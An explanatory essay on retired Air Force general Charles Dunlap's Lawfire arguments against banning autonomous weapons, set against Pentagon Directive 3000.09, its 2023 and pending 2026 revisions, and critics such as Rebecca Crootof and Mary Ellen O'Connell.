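# Charles Dunlap Jr.'s Lawfire commentary on Pentagon AI policy and autonomous weapons

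## Lawfire and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

Charles J. Dunlap Jr. is a military lawyer and retired US Air Force major general. He served for 34 years and was deputy judge advocate general, the Air Force's second most senior uniformed lawyer, from May 2006 to March 2010. Duke University lists him as Professor of the Practice of Law since 2012, and he is executive director of Duke Law School's Center on Law, Ethics and National Security. He is best known for popularising the word "lawfare", meaning the use of law as a means of fighting. He had written about autonomous weapons in academic and military outlets before the current debate, including a 2020 article on autonomous systems and international norms in a Penn State law journal.

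Dunlap founded the blog Lawfire in 2015 and has since written over 500 posts, according to his Duke Law faculty profile, *Major General Charles J. Dunlap, Jr. USAF (Ret.)*. The blog covers national security law, including military operations, weapons, court cases and relations between soldiers and civilians. It also publishes guest posts by other lawyers, officers, scholars and students. Dunlap often introduces these posts, but he attaches a notice that a guest's views are not necessarily his or Duke's. The center also runs a series of longer essays, which likewise express their writers' own opinions. Distinguishing Dunlap's views from his guests' matters for autonomous weapons because he opposes a ban, while some guests want more regulation than he does.

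Dunlap thinks the existing law of war, together with sound testing, should govern autonomous weapons. The law of war, also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law, sets international rules for how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Some civilian deaths can therefore be lawful, and proportionality depends on what the commander could expect before the attack, not on the outcome.

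A weapons review takes place before anyone uses the weapon. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of weapons.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. The latest published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. It binds the whole department, including the armed services, from the design of a weapon to its use in combat. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or autonomous systems that are not weapons.

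The main categories depend on who selects the target. Once someone has switched it on, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype designed so that a person can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur."

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still act alone to find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in. Even a "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follow procedures that maximize the chance that its seeker, once switched on, will find only the targets they chose. Other writers call semi-autonomous weapons "human in the loop", operator-supervised ones "human on the loop"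 and fully autonomous ones "out of the loop".

The breadth of a "specific target group" matters because a broad enough group would allow a weapon that searches for targets on its own to be classified as semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the Pentagon has not made clear how narrowly the group must be defined, and that the directive's examples only suggest that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad. The glossary is firmer, excluding any general class of targets and even a specific type, such as a particular model of tank.

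The article's harder case remains unresolved, though. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The definition doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then search for the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

How a weapon is meant to be used matters as well as how it is built. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril that can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator makes the final call on each engagement, so in practice a potentially autonomous weapon is used as a semi-autonomous one. The directive allows this, but commanders in the field may not switch such a weapon to autonomous use without specific approval,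 unless that use is exempt from senior review.

### Human judgment, testing and senior review

The directive's best-known requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 US government paper on how the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The primer adds that human judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, not manual control of it. Many campaigners and states prefer a rival standard, "meaningful human control", whose meaning is also disputed.

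The testing rules are more concrete. Developers must verify and validate hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface easily and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Later changes to the system require new tests to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. Before the weapon is fielded, testers must also show that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

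The directive allows some risk. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, so the strictness of the standard depends heavily on the officials who apply it.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. For the first approval, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and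 the officials look for demonstrated performance, adequate training, a monitoring regime and a finished legal review. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment can mean repeating the process from the start.

Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at materiel, meaning equipment as opposed to people;
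- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

These weapons still have to meet the requirements on human judgment, testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need," but the waiver clause does not cover the armed services' separate duty to obtain a legal review. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

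The directive does not require a human to approve each shot. On a crewed warship under missile attack, for example, a sailor can activate an operator-supervised defence system that selects and shoots down incoming missiles while the sailor watches and can halt it. Such systems are exempt from the two senior reviews. The directive also does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own outside such defensive roles, including weapons that target people, but these must pass both reviews or receive a waiver.

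According to Just Security, a "natural reading" of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive fully autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon has never directly said so. The directive does not support even that reading, because it sets out an approval process without listing which weapons have gone through it. The Congressional Research Service makes the safer claims that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons and that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has any.

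### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which the Pentagon amended lightly in 2017, already included the human-judgment standard and the senior review. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy* notice quoted it at the time, differs from the current one by one word.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
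|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Selects and engages without further intervention "by a human operator" | Selects and engages without further intervention "by an operator" |
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" | "Appropriate levels" |
| AI ethical principles | None; the Pentagon adopted them in 2020 | AI in weapons must be consistent with all five |
| Working group | None | Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the senior reviewers |

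The 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system," so the loss of the word "human" does not permit software to act as the operator. The Congressional Research Service still quoted the older phrase as the current definition in March 2026.

The working group includes staff from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. It supports the senior reviewers and advises the armed services, when they ask, on whether a weapon needs senior approval.

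Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that handles requests for review, told reporters that one aim of the new text was a common understanding of the directive inside and outside the Pentagon, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). Another official, in an article by the Department of Defense, called the update "a clarification, not a major change." That description is fair for the definitions and the human-judgment standard, but the AI principles are a more substantial addition because senior reviewers must now check a weapon against them at both stages.

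### The five AI principles

The secretary of defense adopted the principles in a February 2020 memorandum that covers the department's AI in general. "Responsible" means that personnel must exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for developing, deploying and using the AI. "Equitable" means that a programme must take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. For target-recognition software, that would presumably include checking whether errors fall more heavily on some groups than others. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff must understand the AI well enough and be able to audit its methods, data sources and design documents. "Reliable" means that a system must have explicit, well-defined uses and must be tested within those uses for as long as it is in service. "Governable" means that engineers must build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences,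 and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

Programmes do not always follow such guidance. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, describes how the Pentagon turned the principles into six "Responsible AI" tenets in 2021 and then into 64 lines of work. The auditors surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Only three of the ten authorised posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI division were filled.

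The sample is small compared with the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February 2026. It also mixes weapons with surveillance and planning tools, and some of the projects were at an early stage. It is a poor measure of compliance with Directive 3000.09, but it suggests that the department can adopt written principles without enough staff to apply them.

The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also changed. In January 2026 the secretary of defense issued a strategy to speed up military AI. According to GAO, the strategy clarified that Responsible AI is to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

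### The 2026 order to revise the directive

The directive is now under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, required the secretary of defense (whom the administration calls the "Secretary of War") to issue an update within 90 days and review the directive annually after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

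The memorandum gives few instructions about the update's content. The update must account for rapidly changing AI, respect the chain of command, and fit a wider policy of faster adoption, rigorous testing and continued accountability for commanders. The memorandum does not specify whether to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the deadline fell in early September. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since the 2023 text, though an unpublished revision could exist. By law, the secretary must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change and explain why it was made.

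Congress may also limit the Pentagon's control over these rules. The department's leadership can rewrite the directive because it is an internal policy, but could not rewrite a statute. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill, finished by the Senate Armed Services Committee on June 10, that would write the existing review process into law. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and makes it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. A central repository would collect data on failures and near misses.

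The same draft, still a committee text that summer, urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It does little to prohibit the technology, though it would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also give much of the work of checking these weapons to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had just proposed to cut by two-thirds.

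## Dunlap's case for using existing law instead of a ban

In the first week of April 2018, Dunlap discussed autonomous weapons at two public events. At Yale Law School, he debated Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar there, on whether existing law is enough to regulate them. On April 5, at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he responded to a lecture by Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer at the University of Notre Dame who wants a ban. He described both events in *Autonomous weapons and the law*, posted on Lawfire on April 9, as a UN expert group met in Geneva to discuss the same weapons. In the post, he calls efforts to ban them "profoundly ill-conceived and, frankly, pointless."

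Dunlap argues that rules written for one technology go out of date as science advances. He says the existing law of war can govern autonomous weapons, and that if lawyers deny this, some governments will claim that no law applies. He also argues that war at machine speed makes these weapons inevitable, and that banning a weapon does not necessarily save civilians. He concludes that effort should go into engineering and testing norms that allow militaries to use the weapons lawfully.

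### Rules for a single technology

Dunlap thinks a technology-specific rule captures a "snapshot" of the technology and has consequences its drafters did not intend. He already held this view in December 2015, when he published *A Better Way to Protect Civilians and Combatants than Weapons Bans*, which recommends strict adherence to the core principles of the law of war. He gave examples in *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post for Just Security.

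His main example is the 1995 protocol that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but lasers that burn people to death remain lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) justified the ban partly by arguing that no prosthetic device could replace sight. Dunlap replied that blind people lead productive lives and that researchers are now developing bionic eyes. He thinks the ban could force an army to kill soldiers it might otherwise have blinded.

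Dunlap makes a similar point about tear gas. Armies may not use it in combat, but the law of war permitted American tanks fitted with plows to bury Iraqi soldiers alive in their trenches in 1991. In his landmine example, self-neutralising mines could close an enemy airfield for a limited time, but a state that has given up such mines may have to bomb the runway, and relief flights then can't use it after the war.

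These cases show that a ban can backfire, but they leave out its benefits. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* points out that ordinary landmines cannot distinguish civilians from combatants and remain dangerous after a war ends. Over 160 countries have joined a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Dunlap answers that "smart" mines do not cause those casualties, and that no treaty has even slightly reduced the use of mine-like weapons. His evidence is the improvised bombs that had killed more than 2,500 Americans. But insurgents planted such bombs, and they are not parties to the treaty, so those deaths are poor evidence about whether it restrained the governments that joined.

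Past weapons bans have had mixed results. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), Crootof writes that the ban on blinding lasers may be the most successful ever, with no recorded violations, but that the ban on crossbows failed at once and the ban on aerial bombardment did not outlast the invention of the airplane. She does not consider the laser ban a good model for autonomous weapons, because blinding lasers and autonomous weapons have so little in common.

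The snapshot argument is weaker against a rule that requires human control over attacks, because such a rule does not refer to any particular device. The rule could still become outdated if machines became better than people at targeting decisions, which Dunlap thinks is possible.

### Crootof's doubts about existing law

Dunlap wrote in 2018 that there was almost "universal consensus" that the existing law of war could accommodate autonomous weapons. More recent scholarship supports him against the common objection that these weapons violate the principle of distinction because they cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected people. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that this objection misunderstands the principle, which forbids indiscriminate attacks and making civilians the object of attack. A weapon that can't tell a soldier from a farmer may still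 be lawful against warships far out at sea. Crootof also accepts that people can use autonomous weapons in a discriminate way.

Crootof objects that lawyers stretch existing law to cover these weapons by analogy, and that every available analogy fails. The law of weapons concerns design and capabilities, while the law of combatants tries to control behaviour through training and accountability. The choice of analogy therefore determines whether an autonomous weapon is lawful. If it is like other weapons, it is lawful as long as someone can use it lawfully. If it is like a combatant, it must distinguish lawful from unlawful targets by itself, which she thought no machine could do in 2018.

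She also considers child soldiers and animals, which can act unpredictably and cannot be guilty of war crimes. But the law bans child soldiers in order to protect children, and has almost no rules on animals in combat. She concludes that states need "new supplemental law".

According to Crootof, people on both sides switch between analogies when it suits them, and Dunlap does too. He insists that autonomous weapons are weapons and that commanders are responsible for how they use them. But when he argues that they could protect civilians, he compares them with tired and angry soldiers. In the transcript of the Brookings event, *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2018), he also suggests that engineers would have to build the law into the nodes of a weapon's neural network.

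An audience member at Brookings asked Dunlap whether autonomous machines are really weapons if they must apply distinction and proportionality, which commanders normally apply. Dunlap replied that a weapons review already requires a weapon to be capable of complying with both rules, and that calling the machines "means and methods of warfare" would lead to the same conclusion. His reply explains why the review applies, but not how reviewers should assess a machine that makes choices soldiers used to make.

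Dunlap reported on Lawfire that he and Crootof largely agreed. In his account, she wanted to keep the law of war, with norms for testing and evaluation and for a state's responsibility when a weapon causes unexpected harm. He told the Brookings audience that the doctrine of state responsibility might need a "tweak".

Crootof's published article, which cites Dunlap's post, goes further than his account suggests. She wants states to revise rules or write new ones wherever existing law is insufficient, and to discuss how much human control all attacks require. She has also argued that states should be strictly liable, without proof of fault, for harm their autonomous weapons cause. But she agrees with Dunlap that a ban is unlikely to work, because states won't voluntarily give up such a useful and varied tool. They disagree mostly about whether the new standards need to be law.

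### The risk of declaring a legal gap

Dunlap feared that "too many actors would want to believe" that the law has a gap. He noted that China had declined to clarify whether it thought the law on the use of force applied to cyber warfare. He also quoted General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian general staff, as saying that an enemy's economy and state administration would face immediate destruction in a future war. Much of that would be unlawful to target. Dunlap thought it was a bad time to tell such governments that existing law could not accommodate autonomous weapons.

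Crootof sees a danger in leaving the law as it is. Under a principle from the 1927 *Lotus* case, which some judges now consider outdated, states may do whatever international law does not expressly prohibit. She also expects governments to interpret general principles in their own ways, and some to field unlawful weapons as a result.

O'Connell's position avoids the problem. In her 2023 essay *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, she argues that existing law already forbids fully autonomous weapons and that an express ban would help to promote and teach that law. A treaty on her model would confirm the prohibition without implying that the law had a gap. Dunlap's Russian example also weakens his case, because a general who openly plans to attack unlawful targets does not need a gap in the law as an excuse. The danger Dunlap describes is a reason to word new rules carefully, but not a strong reason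 to reject them.

### War at machine speed

Dunlap argues that autonomous weapons are inevitable because the advantage of speed "will prove irresistible to militaries around the globe." He draws on the idea of "hyperwar", war in which machines make decisions faster than people can, from a 2017 article by John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain. They argue that human decisions take time and that people tire, while militaries can copy software cheaply and run it without rest. Dunlap also cites James Miller, a former under secretary of defense for policy, who expected the United States to try to keep a human in or on the loop but thought its adversaries might not, especially if their command posts came under attack.

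The argument is most convincing for missile defence, where a system such as the Phalanx gun, in service on warships since 1980, may have no time to wait for a sailor's approval. O'Connell told the Brookings audience that in 2010 she had argued that a human should be able to abort every attack before impact, then realised that this requirement would affect Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system.

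Speed is a weaker reason for autonomy when the target is a parked truck or a person on foot. Autonomy might still help against such targets, because an enemy can jam the link to an operator or because one side has more drones than pilots, but those advantages need a separate argument.

O'Connell would steer research towards defence. Dunlap called the division between offensive and defensive weapons a "false dichotomy" and asked which of the two a police officer's pistol is. Crootof agrees that the difference lies in how people use a weapon, not in its autonomy. But rules can regulate use, and the Pentagon's directive already does this by exempting from senior review some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships.

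A ban is not necessarily pointless even if some states are certain to build the weapons. O'Connell replies that a state that used them despite a ban would be breaking the law, and that the novelty of the technology would be no defence. She writes that people made the same argument from inevitability when states first used airplanes to bomb undefended cities.

Dunlap argues that a ban would mainly disarm the states that obey it. At Brookings, he asked the audience to imagine a daughter in the army killed by an enemy machine that reacted faster than she could, when a similar weapon could have defended her. This danger is serious if adversaries cheat or refuse to join. It is much smaller if a treaty has reliable inspections and wide membership, but inspectors would struggle to verify a ban because a software change can turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

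Recent events support his prediction that militaries will resist limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected conditions from the AI company Anthropic that barred the use of its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) instead treats the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, and urges governments to strengthen them. The episode is also awkward for Dunlap's approach, which depends on militaries applying the law strictly to themselves, although refusing a supplier's conditions is not the same as ignoring the law of war.

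### Civilian lives and human dignity

Dunlap argues that giving up a weapon can lead to civilian deaths, because an army may then use a cruder one or fail to stop an atrocity. He calls this the "moral hazard of inaction". He expects autonomous weapons to have better sensors than soldiers and to be free of fatigue and anger. At Brookings, he suggested that it might one day be illegal not to use them, arguing that Additional Protocol I requires commanders to choose the means that best protect civilians. This overstates the duty, which is in Article 57 (he cited Article 51) and requires only feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian harm.

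O'Connell first objects that nobody can predict what a weapon that learns will do. She imagines a programmer who specifies members of the Islamic State as targets. The system might then learn to attack anti-government protesters in Iran, because much of the data about them looks similar and the Iranian government calls them terrorists. She adds that a weapon could start an armed conflict unlawfully, which would make its accuracy in battle irrelevant. Dunlap treats when to use force as a separate question. That is reasonable when people make the decision, but it doesn't address a machine that opens fire in peacetime.

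Her deeper objection is about dignity. She compares killing by autonomous weapons to robots slaughtering cattle, and holds that a person must be present for any decision to kill someone intentionally. In her view, a machine can only imitate compassion, and even a badly impaired person shows the victim more respect than a machine can.

Dunlap replied that people who expect soldiers under fire to exercise "deliberative compassion" do not know what real war is like. He has his students watch a helmet-camera video of a soldier in Afghanistan who shoots back towards a general area as bullets land around him. His reply concerns how well soldiers decide, but O'Connell thinks a human should decide even if a machine would do it better. If autonomous weapons proved more accurate, her position would mean accepting extra civilian deaths so that humans keep the decision. Dunlap has not shown that they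 are more accurate, however. His post refers to the potential that "many experts" see and gives no casualty figures.

O'Connell and Dunlap both believe existing law is sufficient, but they disagree about what it requires. O'Connell relies on natural law, moral principles that she says bind states without their consent. She includes among these the Martens Clause, a 19th-century treaty provision that appeals to humanity and the public conscience. In 2018 she conceded that positive law, which states make by agreement, did not necessarily restrict the development of these weapons. Governments that think international law depends on consent can therefore reject her conclusion without breaking any rule they recognise.

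### Testing weapons that learn

Dunlap sets a demanding test for deploying autonomous weapons. Whatever a weapon learns, it must use force in accordance with the law of war at least as well as "a fully human system". Its developers must demonstrate this before anyone deploys it, and a commander must have a reasonable basis for believing that it will work lawfully in the particular circumstances. At Brookings he accepted that some versions may never pass and that militaries then could not field them. He would therefore rule out weapons case by case, based on evidence.

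Dunlap was referring to weapons that use neural networks and machine learning, which he called "fully autonomous" and said did not yet exist. His definition is narrower than the directive's, which does not depend on machine learning. It also blurs the difference between a network that developers freeze after training and one that keeps learning in the field. If the network is frozen, soldiers use the same version that developers tested. A network that keeps learning may behave differently after the tests.

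Crootof writes that there is no precedent for reviewing weapons that learn in the field. Legal reviews rely on someone identifying and evaluating any significant change before the altered weapon enters service, but these weapons could gradually become ones that no reviewer approved. She suggests short deployments, regular evaluations and resets, or a prohibition on field learning for selecting and engaging targets. The prohibition would be a technology-specific rule, but the kind of testing standard Dunlap favours could include it.

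Testing is difficult even when the software doesn't change. Crootof thinks a weapon meant only for outer space, where conditions vary little, would be relatively easy to test, and a land vehicle that might fight in very different places would be much harder. Some legal judgments are also hard to score. Testers can count how often a weapon mistakes a bus for a tank, but proportionality depends on what a "reasonable military commander" would consider excessive, and reasonable commanders can disagree.

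Dunlap hopes that civilian industry will solve much of the problem. He argues that neural networks will be in many ordinary products, so companies will need robust ways to evaluate them, and lawyers for injured customers will pressure companies to develop them if necessary. This is plausible for ordinary software failures. But civilians harmed by an unpredictable weapon are unlikely to receive compensation, according to Crootof, so the threat of lawsuits is much weaker in war. Most commercial products also don't face an enemy trying to deceive them.

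Dunlap does not think testing norms require a treaty. Brookings' *How can international law regulate autonomous weapons?*, a summary of the event, reports that he favoured new protocols on testing under a UN weapons convention. In the transcript, however, he asked himself whether the norm would have to be an international treaty and answered no.

Without a treaty, much depends on each country's own weapons reviews. Most states do not publicly acknowledge reviewing new weapons, according to Crootof, and critics complain that some reviews are perfunctory or that states avoid them by calling a new weapon a minor modification. The Pentagon's directive requires new tests when a system changes, but the monitoring gaps that congressional auditors found in 2026 and the proposed cut to the operational testing office's budget cast doubt on the department's capacity to run them. Dunlap's alternative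 to a ban depends on that capacity, especially for software that changes after approval.

### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the blinding-laser ban. In April 2018 O'Connell expected the talks to produce a "tangible legal development" by November, either a new protocol or at least a declaration on meaningful human control. Dunlap disagreed. He expected no substantive agreement in the near future that included the major military powers, because he thought the technology was neither advanced enough nor well enough understood.

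Dunlap was right that no such protocol would follow. In a 2023 essay, O'Connell blames China, Russia and the United States for blocking a ban. In February 2026, Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* still described the talks as an effort to determine whether new binding rules were needed, with another debate over draft language due in March. But Dunlap's explanation was incomplete, because the technology advanced a great deal in those eight years and the major powers still did not agree.

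In November 2026 governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, but they left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Dunlap hoped in 2018 that the talks would help norms develop, particularly on testing and evaluation, so a nonbinding text with strong testing standards would be close to what he wanted. A binding treaty joined by the major powers would prove him wrong, because he told the Brookings audience that states would never reach one.

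## Human judgment or human control: the directive, its critics and Lawfire's guest essays

In his April 2018 post *Autonomous weapons and the law*, Dunlap quoted the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and asked how to engineer an "appropriate" level into a machine-learning system. He was asking about weapons that learn, the only ones he calls "fully autonomous".

His question can mean two things. In the directive, the judgment belongs to commanders and operators, while engineering judgment into a system suggests that the software should decide as well as a person would. Dunlap seems to have had the second meaning in mind. When an audience member at Brookings asked how AI could assess proportionality, he answered that it would have to meet the legal standard of a reasonable commander. Developers would test "scenario after scenario" until they knew it was at least as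 good as a human. (The Brookings transcript credits this answer to the moderator, Ted Piccone, but Piccone had just called on Dunlap, and the answer closely follows Dunlap's post.) Such tests would measure the quality of a machine's decisions. The directive and the supporters of "meaningful human control" disagree about how much a person must still decide, which the tests would not measure.

### The Phalanx gun

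The Phalanx is a radar-controlled gun that defends warships at close range. It can search for, track and fire at targets by itself. Dunlap's post calls it semi-autonomous because a human supervises it and because it can attack only "specific target groups" that an operator has identified, such as missiles, boats and planes.

Neither reason fits the directive. The 2012 text, in force when Dunlap wrote, already classed a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor could override it. Missiles, boats and planes are also general classes of target, which do not count as specific target groups under the current glossary. Heller (2023), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, gives the Phalanx as an example of an autonomous weapon with a long history of defensive use. Four days before his post, Dunlap himself told the Brookings audience that the gun "has a fully autonomous mode".

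The gun's classification depends on its mode. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that a sailor normally controls the gun directly but can switch on an automatic mode when there are more threats than a person can track and engage. The gun is at most semi-autonomous under direct control, because a person selects the targets. In automatic mode, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

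Whether the Phalanx counts as autonomous makes little difference to the Navy, because the directive exempts this kind of ship defence from senior review. It matters more to Dunlap's argument. If the Phalanx is autonomous, the United States has had autonomous weapons since 1980, which supports his view that existing law can govern them. But its record is weak evidence about the learning weapons in his question, because the gun does not learn and a missile flying at a warship is far easier to identify as a lawful target than a person in a street.

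### The two standards applied to the gun

O'Connell told the Brookings audience that "meaningful human control" could be light, along American lines, or heavy. For the heavy version she cited four conditions from Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots. A commander or operator must have full awareness of the specific attack, be able to perceive unexpected changes, be able to suspend or abort the attack, and have time to deliberate on its significance. For a Phalanx in automatic mode, the two standards would require roughly the following:

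| Stage | Appropriate human judgment | Heavy human control |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Realistic tests, a legal review and an interface that trained operators understand | The same, plus displays and controls that let a person follow and abort each attack |
| Activation | A commander authorises the gun and a trained sailor switches on automatic mode | A person also knows the circumstances of the specific attack |
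| During the attack | A sailor supervises and can stop the gun, but does not approve each shot | A person notices changes, has time to deliberate and can abort each attack |

The gun meets the first standard but probably fails the second, because in automatic mode nobody has time to deliberate about each incoming threat. Horowitz and Paul Scharre warn in a 2015 paper, quoted in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), that supervisors of such defences may be too slow with the off switch to prevent a wrong engagement, though they can stop the system afterwards.

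Even strict critics may not want to give up these guns. Human Rights Watch writes that the directive's exemption for defences against incoming equipment "may be legitimate". The stricter standard therefore needs an exception for them. The directive's standard has the opposite weakness, because the wording that allows these guns could also permit a drone that hunts people across a city, if senior officials considered the level of judgment appropriate.

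The most important human decisions may come before the attack. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides human judgment among developers, who choose the training data and design the interface; commanders, who limit the area, duration and permitted targets; and operators, who guide, observe and terminate the attack. In some ways operators have the least control, because they get tired, trust machines too much and may rely on an interface that hides uncertainty. The article recommends that states specify who exercises judgment, when and where. The directive assigns many tasks to each group but does not specify how much judgment is enough.

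On the Brookings panel with Dunlap, Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist at Delft University of Technology, similarly described a weapon as part of a system that includes people, software, communications, incentives and manuals, and said designers must consider all of it. He and his colleagues had just published a philosophical analysis of meaningful human control, and he said defining it had been "a very hard job". Dunlap also wanted legal limits built into the engineering from "the very beginning", which he said would require lawyers who understand the technology.

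But van den Hoven did not think good design could justify every weapon. He endorsed a European ethics group's position that delegating the choice to kill to a fully autonomous machine is "beyond the pale". Dunlap would allow the delegation if tests showed that the machine could comply with the law of war. Van den Hoven objects to the delegation itself, so more testing cannot settle their disagreement.

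### Horowitz's case for flexibility

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, defines appropriate judgment as an informed human decision, made before the use of force, that ensures accountability and compliance with the law. He considers three future weapons.

The first is an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where the enemy has cut communications. A commander authorises the attack and an operator launches the missile, but nobody can overrule it afterwards. Horowitz compares it to existing radar-guided missiles, but with a smarter seeker. In his second example, a commander sends uncrewed aircraft to find and attack enemy bombers in an active war zone, and remains responsible for the mission. The third is an autonomous tank, which would probably need much more human oversight and narrower missions because fighting on land is so varied. His rule of thumb is that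 the "cleaner" the battlefield is, the easier autonomy is to use. He also expects that proving software can recognise ships and planes will be easier than proving it can judge whether a person is a combatant.

He objects that "meaningful human control" implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. This is a good argument against requiring that people be able to abort every attack, since nobody can call back an artillery shell. It is less convincing against a rule about who selects the target. The crew choose where to aim the shell, whereas the new missile makes part of that choice after launch. A commander who authorises attacks on bombers over a wide area has made a judgment about the mission, but not about each aircraft.

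The missile is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's principle that its AI be "governable", because nobody can stop it after launch. It might comply by breaking off its attack automatically, but Horowitz does not discuss the problem.

He also worries that officials avoid useful weapons because they wrongly believe the directive bans them, restricts research on them or requires a "human in the loop". Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) made a similar mistake when it reported that the 2012 directive requires humans to be "in control" of automated weapons. The article also quotes Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, who feared that the new AI principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" because "appropriate" can mean many things. Her complaint applies equally to the directive's use of the word. Horowitz's rule about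 clean battlefields would make the word more precise, but it is his own guidance and is not in the directive.

### Criticism of the 2023 text

No Lawfire post on the 2020 AI principles or the 2023 update has been found, so Dunlap's 2018 remarks should not be taken as his opinion of either. Other specialists mostly saw the update as a clarification, as Kahn (2023) concluded in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*. Experts told Breaking Defense that the updated text, which had grown from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart, made the process easier to follow without imposing major new limits.

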